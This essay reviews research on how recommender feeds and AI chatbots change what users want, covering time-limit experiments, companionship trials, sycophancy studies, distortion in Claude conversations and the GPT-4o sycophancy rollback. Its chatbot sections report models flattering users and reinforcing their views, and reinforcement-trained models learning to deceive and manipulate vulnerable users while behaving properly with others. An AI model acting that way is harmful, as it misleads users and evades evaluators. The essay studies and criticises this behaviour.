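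To look for problems with self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily limits on their future use, without paying them to do so. These participants used the apps about 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day over twelve weeks. People who expect to agree with their later choices have no reason to restrict them, so the limits suggest that many users disapproved in advance of some of what they would otherwise do. The limits therefore reflect a post-adoption preference that people hold when planning ahead. They also come close to reflecting a second-order preference, because people who set them don't want to act on a desire they expect to have. But setting a limit takes only a moment, so it doesn't show what people would endorse after longer thought.

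Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a mathematical model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that average applied to Maya, self-control problems would account for 28 of her 90 minutes. The remaining 62 would still be well above the 40 she says she would choose. The estimate depends on the model and on data from 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people spent their days. By this estimate, self-control problems don't explain most social media use, although the word "addiction" in the paper's title might suggest that they do.

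*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a newer field experiment that inserted reminder videos into some users' feeds for a week. The effect on app use was 12.8 per cent at first and 5 to 6 per cent in later weeks. The effect on use at night was 87 per cent at first and still 22 per cent at the last measurement. Like the payments in the earlier study, the reminders changed consumption for weeks after they ended. But the recommender also learns from what people do during the intervention, so part of the lasting effect could be due to changes in what it then shows them.

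### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

People may keep using a platform only because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to leave for four weeks while other students stayed. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual reasoning, the apps were worth at least that much to these users.

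Then the researchers asked users about an arrangement in which the other students at their university would leave too. On average, users were now willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Both answers make sense if staying away alone means missing the jokes and invitations that everyone else sees. A student in this position benefits from using the app mainly because it protects her from a loss that the app itself creates.

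These are post-adoption preferences about what a whole group does, which an individual's behaviour can't reveal. A student who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok may be happy with her own desires and object only to the options she has. We also can't learn from her answer what she would want if TikTok had never existed, since she has to imagine that world while living in one that has TikTok. Students at one university share more of their social lives than most adults do, so the results may not apply to most adults. And someone willing to do without an app for four weeks might not want to lose it for good. Still, the results make it hard to treat daily use as a sign of approval. If Maya's friends all send her clips, she may have good reason to open the app every evening and still wish that none of them had it.

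### What users say they want to see

Users can also approve or disapprove of individual posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues surveyed about 800 Twitter users in early 2023 on the posts the algorithm chose for them and the posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose to those in the chronological feed. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less hostile, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

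This study asked users what they wanted after they had already started using the platform, so their answers, like YouTube's star ratings, don't show what they wanted when they joined. The finding about preferences was also specifically about political posts, so it doesn't show that users disliked their feeds as a whole or would have been happier with a chronological one.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looks at the same problem among Americans aged 18 to 24. The researchers used surveys and interviews to compare the news participants said they valued with the news they engaged with. They then asked participants who showed a gap to design a feed for an invented user, since people may be more candid when the choices aren't about themselves. Participants said they put quality first and blamed the gap on feeds that put engagement first.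 They may be right, but people tend to give flattering accounts of their own behaviour. Someone who means to read about the budget but clicks on a celebrity divorce would show the same gap even if the feed gave both stories equal space.

### What a decisive study would measure

To settle both questions, a study would have to begin before people adopt the product. Researchers would ask non-users what they want from it, how much time they want to spend on it, and which changes in their own tastes they would welcome. They would have recorded that Maya wanted 20 minutes of cooking lessons, and whether she minded the app introducing her to anything else.

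The researchers would then give the product to some people and not others. To capture the influence of friends, they would have to do this for whole schools or towns, while withholding it from a few individuals in the places that received it. Comparing those individuals with their neighbours would show the effect of a person's own feed, and comparing towns with and without the product would show the effect of everyone's feeds. After a year or more, some users would give the product up, creating the group missing from the experiment on X, people who had switched the algorithm on and then off again.

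Lerman argues that researchers should measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, and should ask people directly what they want on reflection. To measure tastes apart from the feed, researchers could offer everyone the same unranked list of videos, away from the app, and see what they choose. People who had never used the app would need time to sample the videos first, because otherwise researchers could mistake unfamiliarity for a difference in taste. To measure whether users approve of their use on reflection, researchers could explain how the feed ranks items, have users go without it for several weeks, and then ask how much of their earlier use they approve of.

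Asking people what they want could affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They conclude that asking about preferences can help to form them. A careful study would use all three methods and question some participants only at the end, to check whether a year of surveys had changed the others.

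Such a study would be hard to run for an established platform, because few adults in rich countries have never used a feed, and researchers can't keep a whole town off Instagram for a year. A new product would be a better subject if its company released it in some places before others and gave independent researchers access from the first day. Schools that delay smartphones could also be studied, though their pupils would still have siblings and friends elsewhere who use them.

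## Do AI assistants and companions change what people want, and do users approve?

Suppose Maya is thinking of dropping her evening class. Her feed could show her clips about cosy nights in, but it couldn't respond to her reasons for keeping the class, as a chatbot could. If she typed that the class was expensive but she would miss the people, the chatbot could suggest a cheaper class, ask how she felt on the way home last week, or tell her she deserved a rest. People normally change one another's minds by exchanging reasons, so a conversation may pass a test of acceptable influence that a feed fails. But if Maya reflects on the decision in the chat, the chatbot also influences the reflection we would rely on to find out what she endorses.

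Unlike a ranked list of clips, a chatbot can also express attachment. It can tell Maya that it missed her and ask how her father is doing in hospital.

Companies also train the two kinds of system on different signals. Feeds learn mainly from what people do, while chatbots have learned largely from which answers people prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a company trains a "preference model" to predict people's judgements of answers, then uses the model's predictions as the reward for training the chatbot. People give their approval only after reading the answer, so this training resembles final reward, even though approval seems closer than a click to what people endorse.

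### A month with a friendly chatbot

The most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want comes from a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, ranging from very friendly to very cold, by adjusting the model's internal activity. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and avoided all this. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a subject to discuss, either personal matters or British policy.

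The researchers asked whether liking the chatbot and wanting it would diverge, as they can in addiction, when someone craves a drug more while enjoying it less. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad people felt when conversations ended, and at the end of the month how much they wanted AI companionship in future. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

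| Measure | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| How helpful | No detectable difference |

Liking and wanting did diverge. The friendly versions lost most of their lead in appeal, partly because people came to like the cold ones more. But sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with friendlier versions. Users also felt less understood each week, whereas we might expect people in a growing friendship to feel better understood.

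The evidence that sadness rose is weaker than the evidence that appeal fell. Sadness rose only slightly more with friendlier versions of the chatbot, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily growing want.

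The result about future companionship matters more here because the researchers measured an induced preference change directly, which the experiments on feeds hardly ever did. They assigned the versions at random and asked about this wish before and after the month. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. But the comparison was with a cold chatbot rather than no chatbot, so part of the gap could come from cold versions putting people off. Also, a third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

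Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would have shown this pattern if both ratings had moved up or down at random. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was about one more for every 11.

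The trial doesn't show whether people were glad to want more AI companionship. A month with a friendly version made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. They felt slightly better straight after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations did no direct harm and that the policy discussions did some good.

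The moderately friendly version of the chatbot produced the strongest attachment, and the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less friendly than the moderately friendly version, and that newer models were becoming friendlier.

### Flattery and the wish to return

People may also like a chatbot because it approves of them. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot agreeing with or flattering its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models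 still sided with the poster about half the time.

To see how flattery affects people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

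This may be a change in belief rather than in values. Someone might no longer want to apologise because she now thinks she did nothing wrong. If that belief is false, we can criticise the chatbot's influence without choosing between her earlier and later preferences, because she would want to apologise if she knew the facts.

The experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, so some people may have preferred the flattering one mainly because the other scolded them. Cheng and colleagues note that a neutral chatbot would have been hard to build, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The live conversations were also about ambiguous disputes, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. After one conversation, the researchers asked people what they would do, but didn't measure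 whether they came back to the chatbot.

People approved of the flattering chatbot, but many didn't see it as flattering and called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". If their approval depends on this mistake, the influence is covert in Colburn's sense, since it would stop working once they understood it. Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. The experiment didn't fully test openness, because nobody told them that the chatbot would have praised them whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people's preferences may shift once they can see the flattery.

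Training a chatbot on its users' approval may reward manipulation and deception as well as flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with everyone else. Tests on typical users could therefore easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it occurs in real chatbots.

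### Value judgements in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. The study covers distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. By its definition, a value judgement is distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's values, meaning the deeper principles that guide her across many situations. Suppose someone values an old forest and knows that a building project would destroy it. If a conversation subtly pressures her into thinking that economic needs should come first, it has distorted her judgement even though she has the facts right. Simply changing someone's behaviour or letting her defer to advice doesn't count as distortion.

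The researchers couldn't observe people's authentic values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this with a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. For value judgements, the potential arises when users hand moral questions over to the chatbot. The researchers classed it as severe if a user did this systematically, for example by saying she trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance. They counted distortion as having occurred only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

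| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Realised |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In typical severe cases involving value judgements, people repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and the chatbot gave confident verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic".

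Sharma and colleagues measured user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which people had actually adopted false beliefs were also rated above average. But conversations with signs that someone's value judgements or actions had been distorted were rated well below average. These low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs.

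The high ratings don't show that people preferred to have the chatbot judge for them. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own view. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, whose scores can be used to train chatbots, would favour answers that took over the user's judgement. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how common such answers were.

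### Why regret is hard to find in transcripts

A transcript shows regret only if the person returns to the same conversation and mentions it. Someone who ends a relationship on a chatbot's advice might regret it a year later and tell only her sister. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures probably underestimate how often distortion happens.

Regret can also mislead in the other direction, because people may regret a message that went badly even if it expressed what they felt. The study describes people who sent messages the chatbot had written for them and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Many of these messages had gone badly. A man who sends a love letter written by a chatbot and gets rejected may decide that the words weren't really his, though he might have been proud of the same letter if it had worked.

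The most difficult cases are those in which a user's values have changed completely, because she now judges the conversation by her new values and has no regret to express. Finding no realised distortion of value judgements could therefore mean that chatbots never cause it, or that they cause it so thoroughly that nobody notices. Even if a transcript did show a user changing her mind, we might not be able to tell whether she had heard a good argument or given in to pressure.

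Researchers can learn more by asking people directly, especially people who have stopped using a chatbot. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is an interview and diary study of 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Some of these relationships had ended, so those participants could look back on them. But a study of 16 volunteers, recruited mostly through online communities, can't show how common regret is or whether the chatbots caused any change.

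Many people in such relationships may not have wanted one beforehand. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community about AI partners, which found that several users had started using AI for practical tasks and become attached unintentionally. Like Tom's move from pop to opera, their attachment could have formed without any single decision they could have approved in advance.

### GPT-4o, flattery and attachment

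OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that users can reject one result of training on their approval and then fight to keep a model they have grown attached to. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

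OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a later explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers had sensed that something was off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. Despite that early approval, the update failed within days of wider use.

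OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should discourage flattery that soon annoys people. But it could also reward a chatbot for making users more attached to it over months, because attached users may keep saying they are satisfied. Designers face the same problem when they optimise a feed for longer-term results to avoid clickbait.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, which other software uses to connect to the model. Protesters using the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors cold and soulless. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o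 Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning. Please let us choose the earlier model again."

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. This reading fits some users much better than others. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27 per cent). Other users had spent months learning how to phrase requests and building their work around GPT-4o's answers. They wanted it back because it was a tool they knew how to use. Some were angry mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice.

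A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), supports this mixed picture. About 15 per cent of the classifiable posts were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about how OpenAI had behaved and whether users could trust the company. Others discussed how much notice people had received and whether the replacement was ready.

The protests are better evidence of approval than a thumbs up, because many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months, tried its successor and given reasons for their view. But the protests are evidence only of post-adoption preferences, and they come from the people who cared most. Someone who felt relieved to lose the model had little reason to post about it. The posts also can't show what the protesters would think of their attachment after six months without the model. A follow-up survey could find this out, and would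 be more useful than another count of posts.

### What a company owes to attachments it created

The best argument that a company owes something to attached users is that it helped cause the attachment. Suppose a doctor prescribes sleeping pills and the patient comes to depend on them. The doctor owes her help in coming off them, whether or not the prescription was a mistake, but doesn't have to keep prescribing them forever. A company that gives its chatbot a warm personality and earns money when people return is in a similar position. It can also foresee some distress, since people in Kirk's trial felt sadder at the end of conversations when they were about to lose a chatbot they had used for only four weeks. Users also can't keep a copy of the chatbot themselves. Only OpenAI, for example, could keep GPT-4o running for the people who missed it.

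This argument holds whether or not the attachment is good. Terlazzo's account of adaptive preferences suggests that whether to create a preference is a separate question from how to treat someone who already has it. OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has a "responsibility to adjust" because so many people depend on ChatGPT, though OpenAI was discussing how its models behave rather than how it retires them.

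The best case against such a duty is that people often lose things they love without being wronged. When a café closes or a television series ends after one season, the regulars or fans may be heartbroken, but we don't usually think the owner or studio has wronged them. Similarly, GPT-4o's users paid for access to a service, or used it free, and neither arrangement promised that one version would last.

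A more serious objection is that if attachment gave people a claim to keep a product, the most captivating products would be the hardest to withdraw, even when they harmed their users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A company could then use the attachment it had created as a reason to keep selling the product. Keeping the model might not help users, since a month with a friendly chatbot brought no detectable benefit to health in Kirk's trial.

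Given these objections, a company has no duty to keep a model running indefinitely, but it can still have a duty to retire it carefully. It could give people notice, run the old and new models side by side for a while and help users save their conversations, and still withdraw a harmful product, though an urgent danger could justify a shorter notice period. The café comparison is also weaker for more personal products. If the owner had told each regular every evening that she loved them, she would owe them more than a sign on the door. A company that sells an AI partner therefore owes its users more than a company whose general assistant attracted affection it hadn't sought. People who depended on GPT-4o for their work also deserve notice, because they need time to change tools.

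By this standard, OpenAI handled the August 2025 switch badly, since users complained that they had lost GPT-4o without warning. Restoring it for paying users helped, but left out people who were just as attached and couldn't or wouldn't pay. The company did better in early 2026, when it announced in advance that API access would end in February, though this gave people two months at most. That may be long enough to move software to another model, but it is short for someone who had come to rely on GPT-4o instead of a therapist.

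## What designers can do differently

A company that ranks clips by viewing time has chosen to serve Maya's preferences while she is holding the phone over those she had when she installed the app or will have when she is tired tomorrow. Companies rarely describe a metric this way, but Gamba and colleagues call it "a political choice embedded in a loss function" (the formula that training tries to minimise). Researchers often make the same choice. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that many recommender models still treat behaviour as truth and preferences as stable. A common test is whether a model can predict what people clicked next in old records. A model can pass by repeating whatever the previous system led people to, and it gets no credit for finding them something better.

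### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company could mistake what its users consume for what they want, even if it cared only about their happiness. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

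Their model gives each user a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app and wants a certain amount of content. After each item, however, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next one before the deliberate self can stop. For someone who opens the app, the averages are:

Value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Length of a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

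Here v is the value of an item while she still wants more, and W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time. After each item, q is the chance that she still wants more and p is the chance that the item hooks her impulsive self. So 1 / (1 − q) is the number of items she wants, and p / (1 − p) is the number she watches after that because she can't stop.

Suppose Maya watches one-minute clips and wants 40 of them, so q is 0.975. A wanted minute is worth 3 to her, and a minute of anything else is worth 1.

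| Chance that a clip hooks her | Minutes wanted | Minutes watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 95% | 40 | 59 | 61 |
| 98% | 40 | 89 | 31 |
| 99% | 40 | 0 | 0 |

As the clips get harder to stop watching, Maya watches more and gets less out of it. The longest visit she would accept lasts 120 minutes and is worth nothing to her. At 99 per cent, she would expect opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stays away. A company that tested increasingly gripping clips would therefore see viewing time climb and then suddenly drop to zero.

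Engagement and value can also diverge when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a 20-minute cooking lesson is worth 4 a minute to Maya, and her time is worth 1 a minute. She gains 60 from the lesson. If the company pads it to 40 minutes worth 2 each, she gains only 40, but the company records twice as much viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it is either more gripping, or longer and less valuable per item. A company can't tell from the length of a visit whether one of these has happened or whether it has made better lessons that Maya wants to watch for longer.

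The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, much as Elster sided with the self who plans ahead. But it treats those preferences as fixed, a limitation Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose six months of clips led Maya's deliberate self to want 89 minutes instead of 40. Her visit would now be worth 178 by the formula, and the company would appear to have benefited her greatly. Designers can use the model to detect that she watches more than she wants, but not that the app has changed how much she wants.

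### Asking people whether it was worth it

Satisfaction surveys can capture some of what viewing time misses. They produce far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement data. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. A company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If Maya says 40 minutes and the app recorded 89, the 49 unwanted minutes imply that clips hook her 98 per cent of the time.

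A product that follows these surveys serves the preferences people have after they start using it, as they judge them just after putting the phone down. YouTube's star ratings show that a large company can use such answers in its ranking, although the description of how it does so comes from YouTube itself. Minimizing regret would still be a poor goal, because people who never open an app have nothing to regret, and people whose tastes have shifted to match the feed may not regret anything either.

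Elon Musk has described X's goal as maximising "unregretted user-seconds". That would be better than maximising all seconds, but the phrase doesn't specify when to ask people about regret, or how much their answers should count against a click. Stating this aim also doesn't show what the ranking does. In the early 2023 survey, Twitter users didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but that promise has the same limits. Outsiders would need to see the survey questions, the weight of the answers in training and the results to tell whether either company's practice matches its aim.

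### Asking for aims at the start

Designers could ask new users what they want from an app and rank its feed accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed of this kind. The researchers surveyed people about their values, turned the answers into weights and used them to reorder posts from Twitter's usual feed. In one experiment, 141 people looked at pairs of feeds and tried to pick the one ranked by a particular value. This tested whether people could recognise the difference, but not whether they were better off months later. The method also only reorders posts that the engagement ranking has already selected, so it couldn't bring back cooking lessons if Maya's feed no longer contained any.

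*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to move a feed towards a chosen mix. The method divides each category's desired share by its current share, then multiplies the probability of each item in that category by the result. If Maya's feed is 20 per cent cooking and 80 per cent pranks and she asks for the reverse, each cooking lesson becomes four times as likely to appear and each prank a quarter as likely.

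The method serves the preferences of whoever sets the mix. Kruse and colleagues used records from a Danish newspaper and took the mix from its editors, not its readers. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved predictions of what readers had clicked, while giving every category an equal share generally made them worse. But individual readers' lists hardly changed. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the average gap between a reader's top ten articles and the editors' mix fell from 3.80 to 3.42. An older method that builds each list to fit the mix reduced it to 0.50. The older method would suit Maya better, because a good mix across all users could still leave her own feed full of pranks.

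Aims that people set before they start using an app serve the preferences they had at that time, and lock people into those preferences unless they review the aims later. The review should happen outside the feed, at a time Maya chose in advance. If the app asked her at eleven at night, between two clips, her answer would reflect the preferences she had set the aim to restrain.

### What it costs to steer a feed

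Users can already steer most feeds by skipping what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they must look for skipping to be worthwhile. In this model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm favors whatever holds people longest.

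Suppose a lesson is worth 10 to Maya and a prank 9, but pranks hold her twice as long. Skipping a prank costs her 9 points now. If that persuades the app to show her lessons, she gains 1 point on each later recommendation. In the hard case, where so many other users like pranks that an occasional skip isn't enough, skipping pays only if:

Recommendations she looks ahead > 10 / (10 − 9) = 10

If she doesn't look that far ahead, her best choice is to watch the pranks, and the app ends up steering her. The closer the two values are, the further ahead she has to look to avoid this, although she also loses less by giving in.

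Shirali then adds a button that signals disinterest and takes the user a little effort to press. If pressing it loses Maya 1 point, she needs to look only 6.5 recommendations ahead. The button helps because she can tell the app about herself without refusing every prank. This is a theorem about an algorithm that has a perfect model of its users' strategies, so a real button might help less.

Users could give a product much more information with similar effort if it had a control that accepted plain language. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but loves a singer who would distract her. If she skips his songs at work, the app could stop playing them in the evening too. Typing "not while I'm working" would make her meaning clear. Such a control serves the preferences she had when she typed the instruction. It fails if the company ignores the instruction or lets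 her cancel it later as easily as she wrote it.

Users might not have to rely on the company's own controls. Gamba and colleagues ask whether people could have an AI agent build a browser extension that reorders a feed to their instructions. They warn that platforms could make this difficult without banning it. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions that didn't prohibit ad blockers but, according to Gamba and colleagues, substantially reduced what the blockers could do. Google cited security and performance as its reasons. Developers disagree about how much blocking power was lost in practice.

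### Ignoring recommendations to stay the same

A user who worries that recommendations will change her could accept fewer of them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model her taste or opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Each time she clicks, that number becomes a weighted average of her original taste, the current tastes of the people around her and the recommendation. When she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommendation, and her original taste draws her back.

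In a simplified example without other people's influence, a user's new taste is weighted 40 per cent towards her original taste, 30 per cent towards her current taste and 30 per cent towards the recommendation. If her taste starts at 0 and she always clicks on recommendations at 1, it settles at about 0.43. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh propose that she divide her chance of clicking by a fixed number whenever her taste has moved further than she is willing to accept. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original taste, this chance eventually falls to zero.

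This protects her pre-adoption preferences, but she eventually gives up everything she would have enjoyed on the app. The policy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about staying the same. It also has no rule for increasing use again, so Tom would have stopped listening somewhere between the film scores and the arias. And it may not work on real people, because the model assumes that tastes drift back once the clicking stops. The results from X cast doubt on that, because turning the algorithm off there didn't detectably change people's views.

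### Time limits and stopping points

A pause gives the deliberate self a chance to take over. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item that has little value, hooks no one and doesn't satisfy the wish for more content. Suppose the app replaces one clip in ten with a one-minute pause that has no value. In the version of Maya's case where clips hook her 98 per cent of the time, the formulas give a visit of 52 minutes instead of 89, with a value of 68 instead of 31. Pauses do little harm where nobody needs them. If the clips didn't hook Maya at all, the pauses would only reduce the value from 80 to 76.

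Designers can also learn from how people use optional pauses. If many people leave at the first pause, they were probably staying longer than they wanted to. If more and more people choose to add pauses as the company increases engagement, the increase is probably making users worse off.

Pauses and limits serve the self who plans ahead. The best evidence that they reduce use comes from the phone experiment in which people could set their own daily limits. But a message inside a feed may not make people stop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that the reminder videos in the field experiment changed at most one in 400 recommendations, yet raised total use by about 2 per cent and use at night by nearly 15 per cent in the first week. These averages cover everyone assigned to receive the videos. Designers should therefore test whether a reminder makes people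 stop before advertising that it does.

Turning off autoplay makes users choose the next video, but the thumbnails they choose from can also tempt them to keep watching. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of hooking Maya, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent with four thumbnails and 83 per cent with eight. A company that picks the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will often show more than is best for users.

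### Judging quality without counting clicks

Whether people click on a post depends partly on where it appears on the screen. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) tested this by showing 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of engagement by about 40 per cent, but didn't change how good, relevant or trustworthy people thought it was. Asking users to rate quality separately may therefore avoid some of the feedback loop that clicks create.

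Companies have tested such ratings on live users, sometimes for long enough to see the results change direction. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples for a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
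| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking | After a month, views of content rose by about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

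Sigerson and colleagues, many of whom work for platforms, report these tests second-hand. All the outcomes measure use. People may have come back to YouTube more because they liked the better videos, or because those videos formed a stronger habit.

Quality signals serve the preferences of the people who define quality as well as those of users. If YouTube's raters had classed pranks as trashy, the nurse who watches silly videos after a day of talking to patients would have lost something she was right to enjoy. Designers could reduce this problem by publishing their definition of quality and letting users change how much it counts.

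### Holdouts and penalties

The later effects in the table are known only because the companies kept some randomly chosen users, called a holdout group, on a different version for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues say that typical experiments last three days to three months, although at least seven platforms have run longer ones. On social media, a change to the ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, a one-week test would detect only about 15 per cent of it.

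A holdout provides the comparison that other methods need without favouring anyone's preferences. What a company learns from it depends on what the company measures. Companies mostly track use, but they could also ask both groups how long they would choose to watch and what they would like to see. If the company also kept some new applicants on a waiting list, it could estimate counterfactual preferences for groups of users. However, companies keep updating the version under test, so after two years it may be unclear which change produced the result. Short tests also include too many heavy users and may miss people who had stopped opening the app before the test began.

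Penalising a system for shifting users' preferences serves their initial preferences and the ones they would have developed without it. Such penalties worked in simulation, but the shifts were measured against a random feed. People on a waiting list would be a better baseline because they would show what real people come to want without the app. An accurate penalty would still count Tom's interest in opera as damage. It is safer for the company to use the estimated shift to decide when to ask users about a change than to have the system minimise it.

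### The commercial objection

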